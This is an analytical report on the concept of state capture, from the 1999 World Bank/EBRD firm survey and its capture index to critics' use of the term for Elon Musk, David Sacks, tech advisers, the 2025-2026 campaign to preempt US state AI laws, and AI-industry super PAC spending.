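# State capture and AI companies' influence over governments

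## What state capture means and how it was first measured

State capture occurs when firms or individuals shape a country's laws and basic rules for private gain. "The state" here means all of a country's governing institutions, including parliament, the executive, the courts and the central bank. Economists at the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), a lender that helps former communist countries build market economies, defined the term and developed a way to measure it in 2000, while studying Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Critics now apply it to AI companies and technology billionaires, mostly in the United States.

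In the 1990s, post-communist governments were distributing state property and writing the basic laws of a market economy at the same time, while new private fortunes formed around them. *State Capture in Transition*, Joel Hellman and Daniel Kaufmann's 2018 submission to a South African judicial inquiry, argues that this left such countries especially exposed to state capture. A businessman who could get a law drafted in his favor did not need to evade it afterwards, and the advantage could last for years. The most successful of these men became known as oligarchs. Most corruption research at the time assumed that officials extorted bribes from firms that could not defend themselves. Hellman, then at the EBRD, and Kaufmann, then at the World Bank, thought this missed half of the problem, because in many of these countries the firm was the stronger party.

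### Capture, influence and administrative corruption

In *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000) set out a new classification of three relations between firms and the state. State capture is shaping the formation of laws, decrees and regulations through illicit private payments to public officials. Influence is shaping the same rules without such payments, through a firm's size, ownership ties to the state or repeated dealings with officials. Administrative corruption is paying officials to bend the application of existing rules.

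Whether a bribe counts as administrative corruption or state capture depends on whether it shapes the law, not on its size or the official's rank. In *State Capture Matters*, Kaufmann (2024) recalls looking for premises in Kyiv as the first head of the World Bank's mission there. A senior ministry official asked him to commit to paying tens of thousands of dollars into a private account in Vienna before the Bank could rent an office. The requested bribe was large and the official was senior, but this was still administrative corruption because the money would have bought a permission without changing the law. It would have been state capture if a property company had paid members of parliament to write the law on who may own office buildings.

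Administrative corruption, state capture and influence differ economically in who gets the rents, meaning the profits above what a firm could earn under fair competition. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2001) give a rough division in *Capture al Estado, capture el día*, the Spanish edition of their paper. In administrative corruption, the rents go mainly to the official. In state capture, the firm and the official share them. In influence, the firm keeps most of them because it has nobody to pay. They concede that the categories overlap in practice and that one firm may do all three.

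State capture draws on the older idea of regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for that industry's benefit. Regulatory capture concerns only the rules for one industry and the agency that enforces them, while state capture can reach courts, central banks and property law. However, regulatory capture covers a wider range of methods, because it does not require bribery. Kevin Wei and colleagues, who study how AI companies influence policy, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and was caused by industry influence. Under this definition, heavy lobbying followed by a bad law does not establish capture without evidence that the lobbying produced the law.

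These distinctions make the term harder to apply to rich democracies. A company that wins a favourable law through lawful lobbying and campaign spending has exercised influence in the 2000 sense, and may also have achieved regulatory capture, but it has not captured the state in the original sense of the term.

### The 1999 survey

The data that accompanied these definitions came from a survey of firms. Between June and August 1999, interviewers for the World Bank and the EBRD spoke face to face with managers and owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries. They surveyed between 125 and 150 firms in most countries, and more in Poland, Ukraine and Russia.

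Managers rated how much six practices had affected their own business: the sale of parliamentary votes, the sale of presidential decrees, the mishandling of central bank funds, the sale of court decisions in criminal cases, the sale of court decisions in commercial cases, and illicit contributions to parties and election campaigns. For each practice, the researchers calculated the share of firms that reported a significant or very significant impact. A country's capture index is the unweighted average of its six shares.

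In Russia, for example, 35% of firms reported a significant impact from bought parliamentary votes, 32% from bought decrees, 47% from the central bank, 24% from criminal courts, 27% from commercial courts and 24% from party finance. Russia's score is the average of these six figures, 31.5, which Hellman and colleagues round to 32. Azerbaijan scored highest, at 41, and Uzbekistan lowest, at 6. The countries fell into a high-capture group, with scores of 21 or more, and a low-capture group, with scores of 16 or less.

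A separate question identified captor firms, which reported paying officials to affect the content of laws, decrees or regulations. They made up about 9% of firms in the average country and 24% in Azerbaijan, the highest share. The two measures are separate because the number of captor firms is a poor guide to the extent of capture. One powerful monopoly can do more damage to the rules than a dozen small firms competing to bribe the same minister.

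The survey also measured ordinary bribery, as a share of firms' annual revenue, and found that the two kinds of corruption were not closely linked across countries. Armenian firms paid an estimated 4.6% of revenue in bribes, among the highest figures in the region, but the country's capture index was only 7. Croatian firms paid 1.1%, the lowest figure, and Croatia's index was 27. Bribery, the usual measure of corruption, can therefore be fairly low in a country where firms pay to shape the laws.

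### Who gained and who paid

In the high-capture countries, captor firms' sales grew by an average of 31.1% over three years, compared with 8.3% for other firms. Hellman and colleagues describe this as four times as fast, while Hellman and Kaufmann, in 2018, describe it as more than twice as fast. In the low-capture countries, captor firms' sales grew by 13.0% and other firms' by 20.9%, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may be no true difference.

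A regression that controls for a firm's country, sector, size, origin and several other traits shows the same pattern. With the index written as a fraction, a captor's advantage in sales growth, in percentage points, is −23.2 + 119.9 × index. That is a gain of about 15 points at Russia's level of 0.32 and a loss of about 15 at Hungary's level of 0.07. Captors had an advantage only where the index was above about 0.19, which lies almost exactly in the gap between the two groups of countries.

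State capture slowed growth for other firms. Over three years, the average firm's sales grew by 21.4% in low-capture countries and 11.1% in high-capture ones, a loss that Hellman and colleagues report as about ten percentage points. They attribute part of it to insecure property rights. Officials who can sell legal protection to individual firms have little reason to provide it to all, since doing so would end that income. According to Hellman and Kaufmann, captor firms in high-capture countries were more than five times as likely as other firms to see their property rights become more secure, while firms in general had much less secure property rights than those in low-capture countries. This insecurity gave more firms a reason to buy protection.

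The influential firms were old incumbents, large and often still state-owned, with strong market positions, good access to officials and fairly secure property rights. They could get rules changed without paying officials. Captor firms tended to be new private companies that lacked these advantages and paid officials for them. Of the 343 firms in the sample that were captors or influential, only 21 were both. In high-capture countries, 31% of captor firms had recently opened a new plant, compared with 21% of firms that were neither captors nor influential. Hellman and colleagues argue that capture is so hard to undo partly because it draws in some of the most dynamic companies in the economy.

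Low scores also need careful interpretation because they don't necessarily indicate good government. Belarus (8) and Uzbekistan (6) scored close to Hungary and Slovenia, but they had tiny private sectors, highly authoritarian regimes and much of the old command system still in place. The state dominated firms so thoroughly that they had little chance of capturing it, and Hellman and colleagues doubt that the concept is very meaningful there.

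The same pattern appears when Hellman and colleagues compare the capture index with civil liberties, which the American organisation Freedom House scores from 1 (most free) to 7. Capture is low under dictatorship, highest around the middle of the scale, where Russia and Ukraine stood, and mostly low again in free countries. Early liberalisation freed firms from party control before the press or civil society was strong enough to watch the politicians those firms dealt with. The researchers estimate that moving from partial to fuller liberties is associated with an index 15 to 30 points lower. Latvia is a clear exception, with a liberties score of 2 and a capture index of 30.

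### How far to trust these results

These measures rely on managers' answers to a survey. Few people admit to bribery, so interviewers asked about "firms in your line of business", which encourages candour but lets in hearsay. Managers in one country may also complain more than managers in another. Hellman, Jones and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture*, tested for this by comparing managers' ratings of telephone service and exchange-rate problems with data on telephone lines and currency swings. The ratings matched the data reasonably well, with Armenia the one doubtful case. The check is sensible, but managers who rate their telephone service accurately may still be guessing about bribery in parliament.

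A more serious gap is that the sample contains very few companies of the oligarch type that inspired the research, because it leans towards small and medium-sized firms and most of its large firms were state-owned. This may partly explain the finding that captors were mostly newcomers.

The index also fits its own definition of capture imperfectly. Two of its six components concern the sale of court verdicts. A judge who sells a verdict is bending how a law is applied, which by the 2000 definitions looks more like administrative corruption than capture.

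The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Officials might pick out fast-growing firms and threaten them with hostile laws, so that growth leads to the payments and what looks like capture is extortion. Hellman and colleagues answer that influential firms also grew fast yet seldom paid. They also rerun the analysis, using a firm's founding date and the earlier insecurity of its property to predict whether it became a captor. The estimates barely change, though they become less certain. This is only a partial answer, because a firm's age and the security of its property could easily affect its growth directly. The evidence for a link with civil liberties is weaker still, because it is a correlation across 22 countries at one point in time.

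The survey seems to give good evidence that state capture and petty bribery are different things and that captors prospered where capture was common, but much weaker evidence of how much capture reduced growth.

### Legal means and political captors

Over the next two decades the concept grew in two ways. First, it came to include legal conduct. Kaufmann and the economist Pedro Vicente used the term "legal corruption" for undue influence that breaks no law, sometimes because those who benefit helped to write the law. Hellman and Kaufmann name lobbying, campaign finance and financial regulation as places to look for it. Their submission still defines state capture by "illicit private gains" to officials, which fits these legal forms of influence only if "illicit" can mean improper as well as illegal. Second, later definitions often leave out the payment to officials. The NYU Center on International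 Cooperation's *State Capture and Inequality* (2021) describes narrow interest groups taking control of the institutions that make public policy and shutting out the rest of the public.

Political scientists also began to count presidents, ministers and parties as captors alongside firms. South Africa's inquiry into the Gupta business family's dealings with former president Jacob Zuma made the term familiar in a case where politicians were central. Kaufmann separates capture *of* the state, by private interests, from capture *by* the state, in which a ruler and his circle bend institutions to their own benefit. The two can produce similar scores but call for quite different remedies.

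His 2024 index includes both. It covers 172 countries from 1996 to 2022 and averages three percentile ranks into a score from 0 (least capture) to 100 (most). The first rank reflects corruption in the legislature, judiciary, executive and media, and the high court's lack of independence. The second reflects political access and policy: whether the rich hold more political power, whether parties disclose donations, whether candidates buy votes, whether spending serves particular groups, and how openly leaders consult and justify their decisions. The third reflects conditions that favour capture, using general governance indicators and the income and wealth shares of the top 1% and top 0.1%.

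On this measure, the United States has low-to-middling corruption but substantially more state capture. Its capture score has risen considerably since 1996. The score rose sharply during the Trump presidency that began in 2017 and started to fall after that presidency ended. Chile's score began well above that of the United States and stayed level, and the United States had caught up by the end of the period. In a 2004 survey of company executives in 104 countries, the United States already differed from the low-capture Scandinavian countries.

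The American result is suggestive, but no one asked American firms whether they had paid for legislation. The score rises automatically when the wealthiest hold a larger share of wealth, whether or not they use it to influence government. Because the index uses ranks, a country's score can also rise when other countries improve. Kaufmann warns that differences of less than five to eight points mean little. The series ends in 2022, before the disputes over AI policy that have brought the term "state capture" back into American politics.

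Widening the definition was probably unavoidable. A definition that requires illicit payments would miss most of the ways money reaches lawmakers in rich countries, where a careful company has every reason to obey the law and to influence how it is written. But the wider definition is less precise. A court can establish that an illicit payment was made, whereas calling influence "undue" depends on a view of how much influence is due, and reasonable people differ about that. Kaufmann worries that a concept with no limits would fail the philosopher Karl Popper's test of falsifiability, since nothing could count as *not* being state capture.

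One way to keep the limits in mind is to ask the same questions, drawn from these definitions, about every alleged case of state capture.

1. Did the firm shape the making of a rule, or only its application? A contract or a waiver under existing law may be corrupt without being state capture.
2. What did officials receive, and was it illicit? An illicit payment meets the 2000 definition. A lawful donation meets only the wider ones, and where officials received nothing the better word may be influence.
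3. Who gained and who lost? Capture concentrates the benefit on a few and leaves rivals or the public with the cost.
4. Would officials have acted the same way anyway? A politician who already held the industry's view did not need capturing.
5. Could rivals, voters, legislatures or courts stop it? In the 1999 survey, buying laws paid off only in countries where such checks were weak.

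## Elon Musk, David Sacks and other technology investors inside the US government

In the 2000 definition of state capture, the firm and the official it pays are separate parties. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, he gave public roles to people who were also business owners or investors. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, took charge of cutting the federal government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist with hundreds of AI investments, advised the president on AI and cryptocurrency. Officials who own shares in companies affected by their decisions can benefit without being bribed, so a test that looks for payments can miss the conflict of interest.

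### Musk, DOGE and the break with Trump

Musk was Trump's top donor in 2024. Soon after the election, Zenobia Ismail, a governance researcher at the University of Birmingham, put his contribution at around $120 million in *Is state capture coming to the United States?* (2024). A later Raw Story report, *Not 'run-of-the-mill' corruption*, put it at more than $250 million. Musk's political committee also ran a $1 million-a-day sweepstake for registered voters in swing states who signed its petition. Ismail thought this tested the limits of electoral law. Spending on this scale is mostly legal. *American Broligarchy* (Norden and Weiner, 2025) traces it to Supreme Court decisions, above all *Citizens United* in 2010. Those rulings allowed super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates.

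After the election Trump announced the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body under Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy. It was originally planned as an outside group to advise the White House budget office. By the spring of 2025 Musk had purged agencies of staff, replaced some of them with loyalists and cancelled public contracts, according to *The Economic Consequences of State Capture*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* that spring by Elizabeth Dávid-Barrett, a political scientist at the University of Sussex. DOGE's staff gained access to records at the Treasury and the Social Security Administration.

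Some of these actions affected Musk's own businesses. The cuts extended to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which was investigating Tesla's driver-assistance software. Dávid-Barrett adds that the administration ordered more dishes for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and made his companies candidates for billions of dollars in new contracts.

The alliance between Trump and Musk broke down publicly on June 5, 2025. *Trump backs Elon Musk in latest MAGA breakup* (Scribner, 2026) traces the feud to Trump's spending bill and his threats to cancel Musk's government contracts. They later made up, and Musk spent more than $400 million on Trump-aligned Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections. About half went toward supporting one Senate candidate in Texas, who lost. Democrats won control of Congress. *Elon Musk backs away from Trump's MAGA brand* (Barrow, 2026)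 reports that Musk told an audience two weeks later that he was "not MAGA" and felt "pretty foolish" about the money. Trump still called him a friend, and Musk had travelled with him to China that week. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that Musk would get a subpoena anyway.

### The comparison with South Africa

Three writers who described this as state capture, or predicted it, all drew on South Africa, Musk's country of birth. There, the Gupta brothers helped choose Zuma's ministers and repeatedly won contracts from state companies. The clearest example is the tax authority. According to Dávid-Barrett, the Guptas learned in 2013 that the authority was examining them. In 2014 Zuma appointed a loyal commissioner, who purged its managers and brought in consultants to restructure it. The authority then dropped its investigation of the Guptas' companies, and it has fallen well short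 of its revenue targets since.

Ismail wrote before Musk held any public post. She understood state capture as high-level corruption linking political leaders, usually in the executive, to a narrow private group, usually from business. She took three mechanisms from Dávid-Barrett's earlier work: shaping law and policy, steering how officials carry it out through budgets, appointments and contracts, and disabling the bodies that hold them to account. Ismail saw evidence of the first two in the United States. Most of it was campaign money and billionaires' use of the media they own, which shows an effort to choose lawmakers but little about what they then did. She acknowledged that nobody could yet tell whether DOGE would help Musk's businesses. She warned about efficiency as a pretext, because South Africa's government had also cited it when restructuring its tax authority.

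Tyler McBrien, managing editor of the national security publication Lawfare, made the charge of state capture directly in *The New York Times* in early 2025. By his definition, quoted in Raw Story, it occurs when wealthy private interests "can freely direct policy decisions and public funds" to benefit themselves or their ideological allies. The definition requires neither payment nor private profit, but the private interests must be able to direct policy freely. Musk appeared to fall short of that by June 2025, when he was losing an argument over the president's main bill and the president was threatening his contracts.

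Dávid-Barrett also counts politicians as captors. Her essay describes small cliques of politicians, business elites and people who are both, whom political scientists call "poligarchs", bending the state to their interests. In her academic work, she defines capture much as the NYU center does, with no mention of payments to officials. She considers Trump a captor himself and Musk his partner, and argues that Trump gave Musk on his first day the access that the Guptas took years to obtain.

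Her account of the speed is convincing, but the parallel with South Africa is incomplete. The South African episode is persuasive because each step leads to the next: a threatened family, a loyal appointment, a purge and a dropped case. For Washington, she lists purges and Starlink orders but doesn't connect any particular purge to a benefit for one of Musk's companies. She also warns that such captors often stay until the economy is in deep trouble, but the partnership in Washington broke down within weeks of the essay's publication.

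### Sacks and the science council

Sacks attracted less attention than Musk and served longer. He co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures and co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast popular with technology investors. In 2024 he hosted a fundraiser at his San Francisco home that raised $12 million for Trump, with tickets costing up to $500,000 a couple. Trump then made him special adviser, or "czar", for AI and crypto. *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate power in government, describes his holdings. His financial disclosure listed 708 technology investments, 449 of them in AI, by a *New York Times* count. According to the disclosure, he and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto when he took the job, though at least 20 crypto investments remained.

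Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. It allows waivers where the government judges the stake too small to affect the official's work, and in 2025 the White House gave Sacks one for crypto and another for AI. He then advised Trump on the administration's AI Action Plan and on executive orders that removed barriers to building AI infrastructure, and he backed the order against US state AI laws. He also helped negotiate the deal that let the chipmaker Nvidia sell AI chips to China and the United Arab Emirates.

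In March 2026 Sacks gave up the czar post and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Trump created the council by executive order in January 2025 to advise him, and it cannot write regulations, award contracts or overrule an agency. It can have at most 24 members (Gilbert, 2025, *Trump's 2025 Executive Orders*). It ends in January 2027 unless the president extends it (White House, 2025, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*).

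The council's first 13 members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, the Google co-founder Sergey Brin, the computer maker Michael Dell and the investor Marc Andreessen. David Friedberg, another *All-In* host, is also a member. According to *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (Mervis, 2026), the only current academic is the Nobel physicist John Martinis. Under President Biden, two-thirds of the council's 30 members belonged to the national academies. Trump left out Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*).

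The Revolving Door Project argues that the council lets executives lobby the president directly. That is probably right, but the most powerful members already had this access. Huang has said that administration officials were available "every single time I called". The council's membership is therefore better evidence of whom Trump already listened to than of any new power.

Sacks remained influential after leaving his government job. In May 2026 Mythos, a highly capable model from the AI company Anthropic, alarmed the White House enough that it considered reviewing frontier models for 90 days before release. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI and that the delay could slow American labs in their competition with China.

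### How well the charge fits each man

State capture concerns how rules are made, but most of the evidence against Musk is about other conduct. Starlink orders are purchases. Firing an agency's staff weakens enforcement but leaves the rules in place, and access to records may be valuable to the owner of an AI company but doesn't change the law. Tax was one area where Musk might have shaped the law. The South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2025) warned that he should stay out of talks on extending Trump's 2017 tax cuts because he was likely to benefit. Four months later he was attacking the bill that extended them, but Trump signed it.

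The evidence of influence over rules is stronger for Sacks. The 90-day review would have placed a new obligation on AI companies, and Sacks, who had a large AI portfolio, helped to shrink it. However, the evidence is mainly the timing, and other industry figures made the same argument. Trump may also have needed little persuading, since by September he was dismissing fears of an AI catastrophe as a "hoax". Sacks also didn't run policy alone. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* describes Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" for eight months.

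None of these critics points to a bribe. Musk's and Sacks's money went into campaigns, where American law allows it, so neither case meets the 2000 definition of state capture. "Legal corruption" fits better, particularly for Sacks, whose waivers exempted him from the conflict-of-interest rule. His gain is hard to measure. Lighter regulation probably raises the value of the 449 AI investments, but it does the same for every other investor in the industry. Whether the public lost depends on how much good a 90-day review would have done.

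The administration's defence has some merit. Voters elected Trump after Musk had campaigned beside him, and presidents may choose their own advisers. White House spokesperson Kush Desai told Basu that Trump listens to a variety of experts and that his open line to technology leaders had widened America's lead. Most AI expertise is also in the industry. This justifies hiring people from the industry, but not letting them keep their shares. Sacks's crypto sales suggest that an adviser can sell large holdings and still take the job.

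Outside checks also worked, though slowly. *Varieties of state capture* (Ismail, 2025) argues that where institutions are strong and democracy is healthy, captors have to work through formal rules and appointments, which makes them easier to expose and resist. The United States is not among the paper's cases, but the argument fits it fairly well. Reporters could count Sacks's investments because he had to disclose them. Voters rejected the candidate Musk spent the most on, and from January 2027, two years into the administration, Democrats in Congress will be able to demand documents from both men.

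### Who captured whom

Some writers think the state is capturing business, rather than the other way round. *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (2025), in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that this is the greater danger, because even rich and powerful companies are vulnerable to regulatory threats. Russia, which did much to inspire the original research on state capture, is the obvious precedent. In the 1990s President Boris Yeltsin relied on the oligarchs, who gained influence over economic policy. *The Disposable Oligarchs*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, recounts how Vladimir Putin then brought them under control by investigating them and seizing assets.

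Trump has used milder versions of this pressure. In April 2025 his administration banned Nvidia from exporting its H20 chip to China. Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism* reports that by August it had reversed the ban on condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government a share of the revenue. The media company Paramount agreed to pay Trump $16 million to settle a lawsuit, and shortly afterwards his regulators approved its merger with Skydance, in which Larry Ellison held a majority stake. In both cases, companies that needed permission gave money to the government or the president. That looks closer to extortion than to a firm buying a law. Extortion is the older model of corruption that Hellman and Kaufmann set out to correct.

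This reading fits Musk's case fairly well, though he made threats of his own. When Trump threatened his contracts in June 2025, Musk said that SpaceX would decommission the Dragon spacecraft, which NASA uses to reach the space station, but he withdrew this within hours. He also threatened to back challengers to Republicans in Congress and announced a new political party, but by the 2026 midterms he was funding Trump's allies again. The reading explains less about AI regulation, where Trump and the investors wanted much the same thing and neither had to force the other. *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that Trump chose a serving official for the job in October. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, another *All-In* host, had been among the names in circulation, so the choice suggests that the president kept the final say.

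Some executives have since begun to adjust to a possible change of government. In November 2026 Alex Karp, who runs the government software contractor Palantir and gave money for Trump's White House ballroom, told *Politico* that he had been a Democrat all his life and was willing to support one for president in 2028.

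## The campaign to override US state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so many of the binding rules come from US states. Since 2025, the Trump administration, some Republicans in Congress and much of the AI industry have sought preemption, meaning federal action that overrides or blocks state laws. This campaign is closer to state capture than a satellite contract or a seat on an advisory council is, because it would change who may make the rules for AI.

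### From the moratorium to the executive order

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on US state AI laws into Trump's budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed it in the Senate. Axios (2025) reported that some of his colleagues objected that their states had valuable AI rules and that the measure put popular internet grants at risk. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed on a weaker version, but she then abandoned the deal. She told the trade publication MeriTalk that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

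On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise collapsed. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Trump signed the budget bill without the moratorium three days later, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

The idea returned twice that year. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, said that federal AI funding should not go to US states with burdensome AI rules, but that states could still pass "prudent" ones. In the autumn, House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but they gave up in early December.

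Trump then acted alone. On December 11, 2025 he signed an executive order, White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a US state's law. Federal law overrides it only where Congress has passed a conflicting statute or given an agency the power to make a conflicting rule, and an executive order merely instructs the federal government's own officials. The order therefore relied on indirect pressure:

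- The Justice Department had to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging US state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they regulate commerce beyond the state's borders.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" laws. US states on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions, under which a state could keep a grant by agreeing not to enforce its law.
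- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides laws that make models alter truthful answers.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress.

The draft law could not override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or state rules on their own purchase and use of AI. Those exemptions did not bind the task force. The order also told most of these officials to consult Sacks, who was then the president's AI and crypto adviser.

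### What had changed by December 2026

A year later, Congress had passed no preemption statute and no court had ruled on the administration's main theories. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the situation at the end of November. In March the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt US state law.

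The campaign came closest to success in Colorado. Trump's December 2025 order had singled out the state's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. EPIC said that the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed reservations about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it in 2025. In New York, by contrast, the governor signed the RAISE Act later in the same month as Trump's order. The act requires safety plans and incident reports from developers of the most powerful models.

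Proposals in Congress to preempt state AI laws have gradually narrowed. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, leading AI companies would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

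The same two members' FRONTIER Act would bar new US state obligations on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed going further and making the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep laws that protect people more than the federal one does and only weaker laws would be overridden. Her proposal is close to the opposite of the 2025 moratorium, and Democrats take over the House in January.

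### The case for one national rulebook

Supporters of preemption have two main arguments. The first is cost. The December order warns of "50 different regulatory regimes" that are hard to comply with, particularly for start-ups. The second is rivalry with China, since slower American development would give Chinese companies an advantage. (The order speaks only of "adversaries".)

The cost argument has some merit. A developer cannot easily build a different model for each state, so a strict law in one large state can set the standard for the whole country, including for people who never voted for its legislators. A single federal law would solve this problem, and many critics of the moratorium would accept one if it were strong enough. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, celebrated the moratorium's defeat and supported a national framework in the same committee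 statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

The dispute is over what happens before such a law exists. Blackburn argued that Congress could not block US states from protecting their citizens until it had passed protections of its own, and the moratorium offered none. The figure of fifty regimes is a forecast, because most US states have no law aimed at the largest models. The order does not estimate what compliance costs or how much those costs would slow the leading US laboratories relative to China's. Its exemptions would leave companies with different child safety rules in different states. These may be good exemptions, but they imply that some variation is tolerable.

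### What the companies requested and what they spent

In March 2025, OpenAI responded to the White House's call for ideas for the Action Plan by arguing that burdensome US state laws could help China. It proposed relief from those laws for companies that worked voluntarily with the federal government. The House moratorium two months later was more generous, since it covered every company and required no cooperation. The December order repeats the industry's arguments about cost and foreign rivals, but adds a complaint about "ideological bias" in AI models that comes from Trump's own politics. One would expect the shared arguments whether the companies had persuaded the administration or the two had agreed from the start.

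The best-known estimate of the money behind the campaign comes from *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025), published by the consumer group Public Citizen. It counts more than $1.1 billion in "influence spending" by large technology companies and their investors since the start of the 2024 election cycle: $764.5 million in political spending, $314 million in federal lobbying and $48.6 million for Trump's inauguration and his White House ballroom.

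Musk accounts for $351 million of the political spending. Jeffrey Yass, an investor in TikTok's owner ByteDance, and his wife account for another $116 million. Together, these sums are about 41% of the $1.1 billion total, but Musk and Yass both had many interests besides US state AI laws. About $103 million came from donors who favor Democrats, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The political total includes some money that donors had only pledged.

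The lobbying figure covers all lobbying by these companies in the first three quarters of 2025, whatever the subject. Only the drug industry spent more, at $341 million. Meta spent $19.8 million, Amazon $14 million, Google's parent company Alphabet $10.4 million and Nvidia $3.5 million. But the categories also include eBay, Samsung and the video game industry's trade association. The ballroom money includes $22 million from Google's settlement of a lawsuit that Trump had brought over his suspension from YouTube.

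The count also excludes lobbying in 2024 and in US state capitals, where the industry fights many of these laws directly. The amount spent on preemption could still be far below $1.1 billion, and it can't be estimated from Claypool's figures. They do establish that the industry had a great deal of money in politics when the administration took up its cause. Claypool calls money an "undeniable factor" in the industry's power, but he does not connect any payment to a line in the moratorium or the order.

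### Super PACs on both sides

Election spending is easier to connect to AI policy because some super PACs exist to influence it. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

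Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit related to Public First (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. The nonprofit opposes federal attempts to halt state AI rules unless adequate federal safeguards replace them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

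People and companies from the same industry were thus paying for opposite sides of the preemption fight. Both networks support some guardrails, however, and their positions on protecting children online overlap, according to a news story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office republished. Leading the Future also says it supports AI regulation, provided that Congress takes the lead.

The two networks clashed most directly in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of everything the networks spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher,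 who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give Leading the Future an obvious ally.

Bores complained during the campaign that such spending would deter other legislators from regulating AI, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). An observer quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) likewise thought a main purpose was to send a message to other candidates, since one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law. This kind of influence is hard to detect because its effect would be that legislators don't introduce bills they otherwise would have.

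By election day in November, AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, $50.2 million of it to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans. These figures come from Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending (White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). Much of the tilt toward Democrats probably comes from the New York primary, where both sides spent money to help one Democrat beat another.

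After New York, the networks became more cautious. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Among competitive general election races, the industry spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. According to Stan, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the AI money at nearly $4.1 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost. The faction that Anthropic supports could claim one win in Colorado, where Manny Rutinel unseated a Republican congressman whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics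 was clearly not working.

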